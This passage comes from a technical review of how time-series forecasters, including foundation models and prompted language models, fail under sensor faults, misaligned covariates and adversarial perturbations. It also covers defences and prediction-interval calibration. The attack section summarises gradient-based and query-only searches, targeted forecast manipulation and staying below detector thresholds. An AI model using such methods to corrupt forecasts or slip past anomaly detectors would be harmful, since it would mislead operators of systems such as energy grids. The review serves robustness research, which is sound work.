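Foundation models that accept covariates can also fail when every value is correct but one series is misaligned in time with another. Suppose a heating plan repeats every four hours, and a forecaster can convert it exactly into the pipe's future temperatures of 22, 25, 31 and 28. If the plan's timestamps are off by two hours, the forecast becomes 31, 28, 22 and 25, and its MAE rises from 0 to 6.0. The shift doesn't change the plan's mean or spread, so normalisation neither causes nor reveals the error.

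Meyer and colleagues found that shifting the covariates by 16 hours relative to the target roughly doubled the t0 model's loss. The model's architecture may explain this. t0 combines the target with its covariates by attention between patches of 32 steps, so on hourly data a 16-hour shift moves every covariate value by half a patch. Afternoon covariate readings are then matched with target values from the next morning, and a relationship that normally improves the forecast makes it worse.

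A misaligned covariate can be worse than none. On fev-bench tasks with covariates whose future values are known, such as holidays or planned promotions, including the covariates raised t0-alpha's skill score by an average of 6.3 percentage points. If its skill on those tasks is close to its overall 42.2%, omitting them would raise its loss by about 11%, far less than a doubling. This comparison is rough because covariates help some series much more than others, and misalignment does more harm to forecasts of series that depend heavily on them.

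A larger shift also needn't do more harm. In the pipe example, a plan that is four hours out is harmless because four hours is a full cycle. For a covariate with a strong daily cycle, a 24-hour error could do less damage than a 16-hour one, although it would still put weekend values on a weekday. Common mistakes, such as missing a one-hour clock change, cause shifts much smaller than 16 hours.

The timing faults in SensorFault-Bench also misalign channels. They raise Chronos-2's error by at most 18% on ETTh1 and 32% on Traffic. But they distort the target channels too, and the compression fault fills an average of 29% of the altered stretch with a repeated final value, which partly mimics a stuck sensor. To isolate misalignment, experimenters would have to leave the target's history intact and shift only the covariates, by one hour, several hours and a whole day. Comparing these forecasts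 with ones made without covariates would show how large the shift must be before an operator would do better to leave the covariates out.

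## Perturbations chosen by an attacker

An attacker looks for the small change to the data that most damages a particular forecast, whereas a sensor fault occurs regardless of which model is forecasting. Researchers have attacked prompted language models and time-series foundation models this way, and found changes that do far more harm than random noise of the same size. But the researchers define size in different ways, and some of the changes they call small are as large as a serious sensor fault.

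### How the search works

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to each reading, and no perturbation may exceed a limit $\epsilon$. With $f$ the forecaster, $X$ the context and $\ell$ a measure of error, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell\bigl(f(X+\delta),\,f(X)\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_t|\le\epsilon \ \text{ for every } t .$$

The true future would be a better reference than the clean forecast $f(X)$, but the attacker doesn't know it yet.

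Suppose a forecaster predicts the pipe's temperature in hour 12 by taking the reading from hour 8 and adding the change since hour 4. The forecast is $2x_8 - x_4$, or 26 degrees. If an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.5 degrees, raising hour 8 and lowering hour 4 moves the forecast to 27.5, and doing the opposite moves it to 24.5. The true temperature is 28, so the first attack reduces the error from 2.0 to 0.5 and the second raises it to 3.5. The attacker can't tell which attack will increase the error without knowing the true temperature in hour 12.

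For a linear forecaster with weights $w_t$, the largest possible shift and the typical shift from independent noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ are

$$\epsilon\sum_t |w_t| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t w_t^2}.$$

In the pipe example these are 1.5 and 1.1 degrees. The difference is greater for forecasters that combine many readings. If a forecast is the plain average of 96 readings, an attack can shift it by $\epsilon$, while noise typically shifts it by a tenth of that. A miscalibrated sensor with a constant offset of $\epsilon$ shifts this forecast as far as the best attack does.

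Neural networks have no such simple formula, so the attacker has to search. Someone who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each reading. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compute the gradient 300 times, each time moving the readings slightly in the harmful direction and pulling back any that exceed the limit.

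An attacker without access to the model's parameters can submit altered inputs and observe the forecasts. One method tries a change, keeps it if the forecast moves further from the original, and otherwise tries the opposite change. Another estimates the gradient from the effects of tiny changes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method that computes the gradient from the parameters usually damaged the forecasts most, and the method that estimates the gradient damaged them least.

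### Attacks on language-model forecasters

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on LLMTime, run on four different language models, as well as on Time-LLM, which adapts GPT-2 to read time series, and TimeGPT, a commercial time-series foundation model. For comparison, it included iTransformer and TimesNet, which are trained on the dataset they forecast. Each model received 96 readings and predicted the next 48.

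The attacker could query the model but had no access to its parameters, its training data or the true future values. The attack pushes the forecast towards a target of random noise with the same mean and spread as the input. It adds a small random test signal to the readings, checks whether the forecast moves closer to the target, and uses the result to choose which way to change the readings. In the published formula, every reading moves by the maximum allowed amount, either with the test signal or against it. This search is crude, and a more thorough one might find more harmful changes.

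Liu and colleagues limited the perturbations to 2% of each dataset's mean and also tested random noise of the same intensity. We calculated the average increase in MAE across their five datasets from the published errors.

| Forecaster | Increase from noise (%) | Increase from attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 6 | 26 |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 11 | 30 |
| LLMTime with Llama 2 | 6 | 12 |
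| LLMTime with Mistral | 8 | 13 |
| Time-LLM | 7 | 33 |
| TimeGPT | 3 | 25 |
| iTransformer | 6 | 10 |
| TimesNet | 1 | 4 |

The attack raises the MAE more than noise does in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap for GPT-4 is on road traffic in Istanbul, where its error rises by 56% under attack and 11% under noise. TimeGPT's average increase comes mostly from two datasets, weather (65%) and exchange rates (51%). On the other three, its error rises by only 1 to 5%.

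Liu and colleagues conclude that language-model forecasters are generally less robust than the dataset-trained ones. The averages support this for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Time-LLM, but Llama 2 and Mistral lose only slightly more accuracy than iTransformer. Small differences may also be due to chance, since noise lowered GPT-3.5's error on one electricity-transformer dataset by 8%.

The size of a limit set at 2% of the mean depends on where the measurement scale has its zero. For the pipe, the limit is 0.5 degrees in Celsius, or 13% of the readings' standard deviation. In kelvin, the same readings have a mean of 298.65, so the limit becomes 6 degrees, more than one and a half standard deviations. Exchange rates may have a similar problem, since they can stay far from zero while changing little from day to day. Noise also did the most harm on the exchange-rate dataset, raising the error by an average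 of 12%, compared with 3 to 7% on the others.

### Attacks on time-series foundation models

Zhang and colleagues attacked six pretrained models on eight datasets from GIFT-Eval, using contexts of 128 steps. They varied both the limit and the share of readings the attacker could change, and by default changed the readings closest to the forecast. The table gives degradation ratios calculated from their published averages of MAE, normalised by the size of the outcomes. The gradient method doesn't work on Chronos and TabPFN-TS because both sort values into discrete bins.

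| Model | Attack with gradients | Attack with queries only |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (200M parameters) | 34.1 | 3.2 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 2.4 |
| Moirai | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| UniTS | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| TimeMoE | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Chronos | – | 1.4 |

TimesFM is by far the most vulnerable. Judging by the published averages, the gradient-based attack made its solar power forecasts miss by about 18 times the average output. Corrupted normalisation statistics probably explain little of TimesFM's loss of accuracy, because Moirai, UniTS and TimeMoE also normalise each context and were attacked under the same limits. Most of the loss seems to come from the network's response to the altered pattern.

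TimeMoE appears robust to the gradient-based attack, but the query-only attack did more damage to it, so the gradient-based attack failed to find harmful changes that existed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's gating mechanism, which routes inputs to different parts of the network, disrupts the gradients. The low ratio for Chronos doesn't show that it is robust either, since only the weaker kind of attack was possible.

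Zhang and colleagues also report that accurate models are often more vulnerable, but their results don't show a clear trade-off. UniTS is nearly as accurate as TimesFM on clean data and loses far less accuracy under attack. TabPFN-TS is the least accurate on clean data for seven of the eight datasets, yet it is the second most vulnerable to the query-only attack.

An attacker may want a particular wrong forecast rather than just a large error. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models double, halve or invert their forecasts, or add a steady drift. They reduced the distance between TimesFM's forecast and the chosen target by 58 to 80% using gradients, and by 42 to 63% using only queries. Chronos's forecasts barely moved towards the targets, and in some cases moved away. Changing only part of the forecast was harder with every model.

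When Zhang and colleagues extended the context from 128 to 512 steps and let the gradient attack change half of it, forecast error rose more than sevenfold. The longer context also let the attacker alter 256 readings instead of 64, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of context length.

Zhang and colleagues call the perturbations "minimal" in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with limits of 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input. The variance of the pipe's readings is 14.5, so the largest limit would be 14.5 degrees, more than the 12 degrees between the lowest and highest readings. Because variance is in squared units, converting the record to Fahrenheit would raise that limit to the equivalent of 26 degrees Celsius. On standardised data, the limits would be a quarter to one standard deviation, or about 1 to 4 degrees for the pipe, which is still comparable to the noise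 and constant offsets in SensorFault-Bench. Zhang and colleagues don't test random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the search and how much from the size of the changes.

A follow-up study, *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. It applied the attack from Liu and colleagues to TimesFM and Time-LLM on energy data. It measured relative squared error, which is the squared change divided by the squared variation of the clean series, so replacing a series with its mean scores 1. On the largest dataset, the attacked inputs scored 2.4, which put them further from the original than a flat line at its mean. The forecasts changed less, scoring 0.66 for TimesFM and 0.83 for Time-LLM. These scores compare each model's forecast with its own forecast from the clean input, so they don't measure how much accuracy was lost.

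None of these studies tested attacks on Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 or Toto 2.0. TimesFM's successors may not share its vulnerability, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests the 500-million-parameter version was less vulnerable to the gradient attack than the 200-million-parameter version.

### What an attacker would need

An attacker first has to be able to change the readings at the sensor, in transmission or in the database. Shi and colleagues consider someone who controls or impersonates some of an energy network's smart meters but can't take over the forecasting system. They note that attackers have reached such networks before, as in the Industroyer malware attack that caused a blackout in 2016. But anyone who can send commands to grid equipment can do harm more directly than by distorting a forecast.

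The attacker also needs information about the model. Zhang and colleagues used officially released model files, and anyone who downloads them can compute the same gradients. A public foundation model is therefore easier to study than a private model trained by the operator. However, keeping a model private isn't a complete defence. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that attackers can easily construct attacks without knowing the forecaster.

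Most attack methods compute a separate perturbation for each context (*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, 2026). In a live system, however, successive contexts overlap, and an attacker can usually set each reading only once. With a 96-hour context and hourly forecasts, one reading appears in 96 contexts, and the best value for attacking one forecast may be useless for the next. Tests on separate windows can therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve.

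*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for live data. The attack stores only a limited history and chooses when to act. The largest reported increase in prediction error was by a factor of 2.42, with fewer than 10% of time steps altered.

The attacker may also have to avoid detection. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* tested attacks that had to stay below a detector's alarm threshold. With a neural detector, the forecaster's MAE rose almost sixfold on San Francisco traffic, by 14% on river flow and by 0.3% on US births. A model's built-in anomaly detector may offer little protection. Shi and colleagues gave TimeGPT's detector a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, never exceeded 0.32 out of 1.

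### What attacks reveal about ordinary faults

A search for the worst change within a limit shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the change it found, so a fault within that limit could still move the forecast further. In three of Liu and colleagues' 40 comparisons, random noise did more harm than the attack. The limit also excludes many faults. A test that changes the pipe's readings by at most 0.5 degrees can't bound the damage from a 20-degree spike or a stuck sensor.

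Attack results don't measure how often harmful changes occur. An attacker who can add a 20-degree spike to any one of the pipe's eight readings would always choose hour 8 against the last-value forecast, giving an MAE of 19.5. If the spike were equally likely to hit any reading, it would hit hour 8 one time in eight, and the average MAE would be 5.1.

Some faults are much more likely than others to resemble an attack. Independent noise would have a probability of $2^{-96}$ of matching the most harmful combination of signs across 96 readings, whereas a drifting sensor pushes every reading in the same direction. Random noise alone is therefore too weak a test of whether ordinary faults can approach the worst case, and a better experiment would also include an offset of the same size.

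Windmann and colleagues leave attacks out of SensorFault-Bench's scored faults because attacks depend on the model. They require tests that other researchers can replay, that don't depend on the forecaster, and that have a single severity scale. An attack tailored to each model would give every model a different input, and the score would partly measure how well the search worked, as with TimeMoE. They do use attacks to train models as a possible defence.

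Zhao and colleagues object that bounded attacks can't be interpreted as real events, since a setting such as the step size of a gradient search describes nothing an engineer would recognise. However, TS-Fault is itself partly like an attack, because it uses a reference forecaster to help place its faults. Unlike an attacker, it then gives every model the same faulty input.

An attack search could also be limited to realistic faults. It would look for the start time, duration and size of a stuck-sensor or drift fault that most increase a given model's forecast error, rather than changing each reading freely. An engineer could then compare this estimate of the worst case with maintenance records.

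## Methods for making forecasters more robust

Developers can make a forecaster more robust by searching for input changes that harm its forecasts and using the results as training examples. Other methods clean the readings before the forecast, change the model's architecture or combine several forecasts. Windmann and colleagues tested seven methods in SensorFault-Bench, and none reliably reduced the damage on all four datasets. The most effective ones removed about a third of the relative loss of accuracy on the pollution and turbine data. All the models in this test were trained on the dataset they forecast, so the results are only indirect evidence about foundation models such as Chronos-2.

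### Checking and cleaning the input

The simplest check compares each reading with the limits of the instrument or the process. If the pipe can't get hotter than 40 degrees, software can reject the 52-degree spike in hour 7 and mark that hour as missing. A seasonal forecast that fills the gap with the value from the previous cycle then has an MAE of 1.0 instead of 6.0. This check misses a sensor that reads 3 degrees too high. Software can catch that fault by estimating the temperature from other sensors and flagging a lasting difference, provided those sensors are accurate.

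Windmann and colleagues list several ways to repair an input, including estimating a lost variable from other channels, imputation, and separating trend from seasonality with methods that tolerate outliers. They also mention wrappers that let an existing multivariate forecaster run when some channels are unavailable, so an operator could leave out a broken sensor. They didn't test any of these methods, because their comparison covers changes to training, the model or its output.

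Language models could in principle inspect the data automatically. In *TSQAgent*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well they judge data quality. The researchers generated 1,000 pairs of series from shared templates and damaged one series in each pair, for example by adding noise or removing values. Six small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had to name how the two series differed in quality and pick the better one on a given criterion. The models picked correctly in 55 to 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They found 64 to 83% of the real differences, but only 33 to 43% of the differences they named were real.

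Giving the models analytical tools raised the accuracy of their choices to 78–84%. In the full TSQAgent system, one agent selects which aspects of quality to examine, a second measures them with a library of 16 functions, and a third weighs the results and can trigger a recheck. The gain suggests that the models were mainly weak at measuring differences in a long list of numbers, which ordinary software does well.

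Wu and colleagues built the system to select training data. When they fine-tuned Timer-S1, a time-series foundation model with 8.3 billion parameters, on the 75% of the data that their method rated highest, it performed about as well as when they used all the data. Checking data before forecasting is a different task, because the operator has one context rather than a pair and needs to know which readings to reject. The operator could pair the latest context with an older, trusted one from the same sensor, but the system's quality criteria include trend, frequency and amplitude, which also change when the process itself changes.

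### Training on perturbed data

Adversarial training exposes a model to the most harmful small changes that a search can find. With $f_\theta$ the forecaster and $\theta$ its parameters, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{|\delta_t|\le\epsilon}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta),Y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum with the same kind of gradient search that attackers use. It takes repeated small steps that increase the model's loss, keeping the total change within $\epsilon$. The developers then update the model's parameters to improve its forecast of the true future $Y$ from the altered context. Unlike a real attacker, they know $Y$, because the training data include it.

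Randomised training adds fresh random noise to the readings in a context each time the model trains on it, but keeps the original target. This takes much less computation than searching for a perturbation, which requires several gradient steps for every parameter update.

For a linear forecaster, we can work out what each method rewards. Let $e$ be the forecast's error on the clean context and $w_t$ the weights on the readings. The largest absolute error within the limit, and the expected squared error under independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, are

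$$|e|+\epsilon\sum_t|w_t| \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^2+\sigma^2\sum_t w_t^2 .$$

Both methods therefore penalise large weights. For hour 12 of the pipe's record, the forecasts $2x_8-x_4$ and $(x_4+x_8)/2$ both give 26 degrees. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree adds 5 to the expected squared error of the first but only 0.5 to that of the second, so training on noisy inputs favours the second. However, the averaging forecast responds more slowly when the temperature rises.

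Fault augmentation trains a forecaster on inputs with recognisable sensor faults. SensorFault-Bench corrupts the training contexts with seven fault families reserved for this purpose, such as a growing drift or bursts of packet loss, and keeps the true future as the target. The model can then learn that a flat stretch or a slow rise may come from a fault, which it can't learn from small independent changes to each reading.

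The adaptive robust loss leaves the inputs alone and changes how training scores errors. Its general form is

$$\rho(e)=\frac{|a-2|}{a}\left[\left(\frac{(e/c)^2}{|a-2|}+1\right)^{a/2}-1\right],$$

where $c$ sets the scale of an ordinary error and training can adjust the shape $a$. As $a$ approaches 2, the loss becomes half the squared error, and lower values give large misses less weight. An error of ten times $c$ costs 50 at that limit and about 9 at $a=1$. This stops a few wild values in the training data from dominating the fit. It doesn't teach the model what to do with a faulty context at forecast time, which is what SensorFault-Bench measures.

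### Changing the architecture

Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) gives a model trained on a specific dataset the same per-context rescaling that most foundation models use. It helps the model follow a series whose level has changed since training, but it also makes the forecast take on the level and scale of a faulty sensor's readings.

*Local Geometry Attention for Time Series Forecasting under Realistic Corruptions* changes how a transformer compares parts of the context. Ordinary attention gives a past element more weight if its vector (the key) resembles that of the element being processed (the query), and it uses the same measure of resemblance everywhere. Local Geometry Attention learns a separate distance measure for each query. One way to write such a weighting, with query $q_i$, keys $k_j$ and a matrix $M_i$ that depends on the query, is

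$$\alpha_{ij}\propto\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(q_i-k_j)^{\!\top}M_i\,(q_i-k_j)\right).$$

If one entry of each vector described the level and another the slope, a suitable $M_i$ could match a peak to earlier peaks by slope even when a drifting sensor had raised the peak's level. The idea comes from local Gaussian processes, which predict a value from nearby observations and adapt their distance measure to each region of the data.

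Kim and colleagues report that their method loses significantly less accuracy on TSRBench than transformer and linear models. They designed both the method and the benchmark, so the result should be confirmed on faults chosen by others. SensorFault-Bench would suit this purpose because its faults include stuck sensors and stretched timing, whereas TSRBench mainly uses level shifts and spikes.

Another approach gives the model information that sensor faults don't affect. *Rethinking the Power of Timestamps for Robust Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes an add-on that models timestamps separately from the readings. If the pipe's sensor sticks at 20 degrees, a model trained on earlier months could still use the time to forecast the next peak. A zero-shot model would gain less, because it wasn't trained on this pipe's usual schedule. Any error in the timestamps would also affect the add-on.

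### Combining forecasts

An ensemble averages the forecasts of several fitted models or takes their median. Suppose $K$ models share an error with mean square $u$, and each also has an independent error with variance $v$. A fault then shifts all their forecasts by the same unrelated amount $c$. The ensemble's expected squared error is

$$u+\frac{v}{K}+c^2 .$$

Adding models to an ensemble reduces only the middle term. An ensemble can therefore have a lower error than a single model both with and without a fault, yet have a higher degradation ratio, because the fault adds the same $c^2$ to a smaller clean error.

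Combining different kinds of forecaster can help more, because a fault may affect only some of them. For the pipe with a spike in hour 7, the last-value forecast is 26 throughout, the seasonal forecast is 21, 25, 52 and 26, and repeating the first cycle gives 20, 24, 30 and 26. The mean of the three has an MAE of 1.8, while the median has an MAE of 1.0, the same as without the spike. But if the sensor read 3 degrees too high for the whole record, all three forecasts and their median would be 3 degrees higher.

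Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to several copies of the context, makes a forecast from each with the same fixed model, and averages the forecasts after discarding the highest and lowest. It is similar to the noise injection tried on language models. Smoothing can steady a model whose output jumps after tiny changes in the input, but it does almost nothing for a linear forecaster, because the effects of the added noise average out to zero. In SensorFault-Bench, smoothing never changed the worst-scenario degradation of DLinear, a linear forecaster, by more than 0.009.

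### The paired comparison

Windmann and colleagues tested each method by training the same architectures with and without it. They used DLinear, the GRU, ModernTCN, TSMixer and PatchTST. PatchTST had no RevIN version because it already normalises each context. The table gives the average change in worst-scenario degradation, where negative values are improvements. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

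| Method | Beijing | Turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.136* | −0.059* | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Randomised training | −0.146* | −0.036* | −0.004 | 0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039* | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.024 | 0.144 | 0.001 | −0.007 |
| RevIN | 0.053 | 0.110* | 0.124* | 0.267* |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
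| Randomised smoothing | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |

The next table gives the average changes in MSE, first on clean data and then under each model's worst fault.

| Method | Beijing | Turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.004 / −0.038 | −0.005 / −0.026 | −0.005 / −0.005 | −0.020 / −0.016 |
| Randomised training | 0.026 / −0.018 | −0.003 / −0.016 | 0.009 / 0.008 | −0.007 / −0.003 |
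| Fault augmentation | 0.005 / −0.007 | −0.001 / −0.008 | 0.003 / 0.002 | −0.013 / −0.026 |
| Adaptive robust loss | 0.001 / −0.005 | 0.040 / 0.102 | 0.033 / 0.037 | 0.075 / 0.100 |
| RevIN | 0.005 / 0.025 | −0.001 / 0.037 | −0.045 / 0.010 | −0.063 / 0.071 |
| Ensemble | −0.009 / −0.009 | −0.007 / −0.016 | −0.005 / −0.007 | −0.017 / −0.037 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.002 / 0.003 | 0.003 / 0.003 | −0.001 / −0.001 | 0.011 / 0.008 |

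The intervals describe how much the effect varies across only four or five architectures. They don't cover the variation from retraining a model, so Windmann and colleagues repeated the whole comparison with two more random seeds.

Adversarial and randomised training help most on the Beijing and turbine data, where value faults do the most harm. The intervals for adversarial training are −0.246 to −0.033 on the Beijing data and −0.104 to −0.018 on the turbine data. Without any added method, the five models' worst-scenario degradation averages 1.38 on the Beijing data, so a reduction of 0.136 removes 36% of the relative loss and lowers the fault-time MSE by about 9%.

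The gains are largest where the linear formulas predict they will be. Noise is the worst fault on the Beijing data for DLinear, ModernTCN and PatchTST, and adversarial training lowers their degradation by 0.335, 0.207 and 0.117. Attenuation is the worst fault for the GRU and TSMixer, which improve by only 0.018 and 0.005. For DLinear, training with random noise works almost as well as training with the gradient search (0.323 against 0.335) and takes less compute. Neither method changes DLinear's error on clean data by more than 0.003.

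Both methods reduced average degradation on these two datasets with every seed. For adversarial training, the three Beijing results are −0.136, −0.341 and −0.170. The second reduction is the largest because PatchTST happened to be very vulnerable to spikes in that run.

On Traffic, adversarial training with the original seed raises the degradation ratio but lowers both the clean and the fault-time MSE. The ratio rises only because the clean MSE falls proportionally more. With one of the other seeds, the fault-time MSE rises as well, by 0.012.

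**Availability faults.** Stuck sensors and gaps do the most harm on Traffic, where fault augmentation gives the largest average reduction in degradation with the original seed. It reduces average degradation with all three seeds, by 0.025, 0.009 and 0.043, although ensembles and randomised smoothing do better with the second. The whole gain comes from PatchTST, whose degradation falls by 0.174, 0.087 and 0.244. For the other four models, degradation rises by about 0.01 on average with each seed. PatchTST with fault augmentation has the lowest fault-time error of any trained model on Traffic in two of the three runs, so the method is useful on this dataset, but only for that architecture.

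Fault augmentation also has almost no effect on ETTh1, although availability faults are the worst kind for all five models on that dataset too. On the other two datasets, the average effect of augmentation changes sign between seeds. For Beijing, the original seed's interval of −0.062 to −0.011 excludes zero, but the other two seeds give average effects of −0.218 and +0.009.

RevIN lowers average clean MSE by 0.045 on ETTh1 and 0.063 on Traffic with the original seed, so a developer who tested only on clean data would probably adopt it. But it raises average worst-scenario degradation on every dataset with every seed, by 0.041 to 0.291, and average fault-time MSE by 0.010 to 0.109.

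RevIN raises the GRU's fault-time error on the turbine data but lowers it on ETTh1. On the turbine data, the fault-time MSE rises from 0.368 to 0.501 and the degradation ratio from 1.064 to 1.445. A constant offset that passed into the forecast in full would raise the ratio only to about 1.20, so some other fault must do the most damage. On ETTh1, where the GRU forecasts poorly, RevIN lowers the clean MSE from 0.664 to 0.523 and the fault-time MSE from 0.707 to 0.667, so an operator would be better off with it even though the degradation ratio rises by 0.209.

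RevIN's average results also depend on fault severity. When Windmann and colleagues drew mild faults more often, RevIN lowered fault-time MSE by 0.029 on ETTh1 and left it almost unchanged on Traffic. Under this weighting, its benefit on clean data roughly matched or outweighed the harm from faults.

**Combined forecasts.** Ensembles reduce error most consistently. They lower average clean MSE on all four datasets with every seed, and average fault-time MSE in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and seed. Most of the gains are 5% of the fault-time error or less. The degradation ratio barely changes, as we would expect if the models share most of the error that a fault causes.

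An ensemble can also protect against an unlucky training run, though not reliably. In one run on the Beijing data, the ensemble reduced PatchTST's degradation from 3.460 to 1.385. With another seed, the single PatchTST model did not have this problem, and the ensemble increased degradation from 1.347 to 1.910. A vulnerable member may have skewed the ensemble's average.

Randomised smoothing makes PatchTST's forecasts on Traffic worse in both conditions, raising clean MSE by 0.059 and fault-time MSE by 0.046, even though it cuts the degradation ratio by 0.104. The adaptive robust loss also raises average clean and fault-time error on three of the four datasets. It gives large errors less weight during training, which is a poor match for a test metric that squares them.

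Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest error on clean validation data. Windmann and colleagues also tried corrupting the validation data and choosing the version with the lowest error in its worst scenario. With this selection method, fault augmentation lowered degradation by 0.090 instead of 0.039 on the Beijing data and by 0.065 instead of 0.025 on Traffic, while clean errors hardly changed. The validation data contained the same kinds of fault as the final test, so the extra gain depends on the operator knowing which faults to expect.

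### Foundation models and users without the weights

Some foundation models already train on damaged inputs, with contiguous patches masked. This prepares them for marked gaps, but it can't teach them to discount readings from a stuck or drifting sensor, because the mask always marks which values are missing.

Pretraining on silent faults would require paired examples of the same history with and without the faults. Windmann and colleagues suggest that the fault families reserved for training could supply these pairs. A model could then learn to reconstruct the clean history before it forecasts, or to form the same internal representation from both versions. They also cite a study that used pretraining to prepare models of vehicle dynamics for sensor failures.

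Of the five trained architectures, PatchTST is the most similar to Chronos-2. Both are transformers that divide the series into patches and normalise each context. Fault augmentation improves PatchTST's forecasts on Traffic, so fine-tuning Chronos-2 on artificial faults is worth trying. A stuck sensor is the fault that harms Chronos-2 most on Traffic, and the packet loss included in the training faults produces similar flat stretches. A fair test would also fine-tune a second copy on clean data from the same dataset, to separate the benefit of training on faults from the benefit of learning the dataset.

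Despite RevIN's poor results, zero-shot foundation models still need some form of rescaling because they have to handle series of any scale. Developers could make the statistics used for rescaling harder to corrupt, for instance by using the median instead of the mean. The spike in hour 7 raises the pipe's mean by 2.5 degrees but doesn't change its median. A constant offset would still move the median by its full amount.

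Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it, with or without faults added to the training data. People who can only send data to a hosted model can change its inputs and combine its outputs. They can reject impossible readings, mark gaps if the service accepts a mask, and leave out a channel known to be faulty. Windmann and colleagues also list ensembles and randomised smoothing as methods that don't require access to the model's internals. Smoothing requires several calls per forecast and gave little benefit in their tests. An ensemble looks more promising, particularly if it includes a model with fixed scaling trained on the operator's own data, because models that normalise each context all shift their forecasts by the full amount of a constant offset in the input.

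## Trusting uncertainty estimates and forecasts on faulty data

When a faulty sensor makes a forecast less accurate, a wider prediction interval would at least show the user that the forecast is less certain. Researchers have measured how reliable foundation models' intervals are on ordinary data, but we know of no published measurement of interval coverage or width, for foundation models or prompted language models, when inputs are missing, noisy or stuck at one value. Users who depend on the intervals therefore have to test them on the kinds of faults that occur in their own data.

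### Calibration and coverage

An 80% prediction interval runs from a forecast's 0.1 quantile to its 0.9 quantile. If the forecaster is calibrated, 80% of outcomes fall inside. The share that does so over $N$ forecasts is the coverage:

$$\mathrm{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_n^{0.1}\le y_n\le\hat y_n^{0.9}\}.$$

Good coverage alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Meyer and colleagues point out that a model would also be calibrated if it ignored the context and always gave the long-run distribution of the series. In September 2026 they published the coverage of four models on the 12 combinations of dataset and horizon from their gap experiment, but with no points removed.

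| Model | Coverage of 80% interval | Coverage of 50% interval | Outcomes below the 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha | 0.798 | 0.513 | 0.889 |
| TiRex | 0.794 | 0.509 | 0.893 |
| Toto 1.0 | 0.783 | 0.467 | 0.976 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.744 | 0.439 | 0.984 |

Chronos-2's intervals are somewhat too narrow, mainly because 15.8% of outcomes fall below its 0.1 quantile. The other three models' intervals cover close to 80% of outcomes, although 12 combinations are a small sample. The last column reflects a software limit, because the t0-alpha and TiRex packages have no quantile above 0.9 and return the 0.9 quantile when a user asks for 0.99. A buyer who stocked to that level, expecting to run short one time in a hundred, would run short about one time in nine.

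Averages like these can hide large errors. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that five foundation models were better calibrated than two baselines and not systematically over- or underconfident. But they pooled all forecast steps, so intervals too wide at some steps can offset intervals too narrow at others. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) scores each step separately for 14 models on 55 dataset configurations, which raises the measured calibration error by 40% on average.

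Errors in high and low forecasts can also cancel out. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, although its coverage over all forecasts looked good. In the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, the average coverage of TimesFM-3's 80% interval stayed between 0.802 and 0.834 at every series length, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 0.583 to 0.921.

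### Why coverage on clean data does not carry over

Coverage depends on the data as well as the model, because a fault in the input can shift the prediction interval or change its width without changing the true value.

Suppose a model's forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and its 80% interval is exactly right on clean data. If a miscalibrated sensor reads too high by $\delta$ throughout the context, a model that normalises each context shifts the whole interval by $\delta$ without widening it. With $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, coverage becomes

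$$\Phi\!\left(1.28-\tfrac{\delta}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1.28-\tfrac{\delta}{s}\right).$$

An offset of one standard deviation of the forecast error lowers coverage from 80% to 60%, and an offset of two standard deviations lowers it to 24%.

Other faults also change the width. The table shows how a forecast for the pipe changes if the network's rescaled output stays the same and only the context's mean and spread differ. As before, the calculation leaves out the inverse hyperbolic sine that some models apply.

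| Fault in the pipe's record | Shift in the mean, degrees | Interval width, clean = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of 3 degrees | +3.0 | 1.00 |
| Growing drift | +1.5 | 1.17 |
| Swings halved | +0.25 | 0.50 |
| Noise | +0.25 | 1.34 |
| Spike of 20 degrees in hour 7 | +2.5 | 2.50 |
| Hours 4 to 6 marked as missing | +0.9 | 1.12 |
| Stuck at 26 degrees after hour 4 | 0.0 | 0.68 |
| Stuck at 20 degrees throughout | −5.5 | 0.00 |

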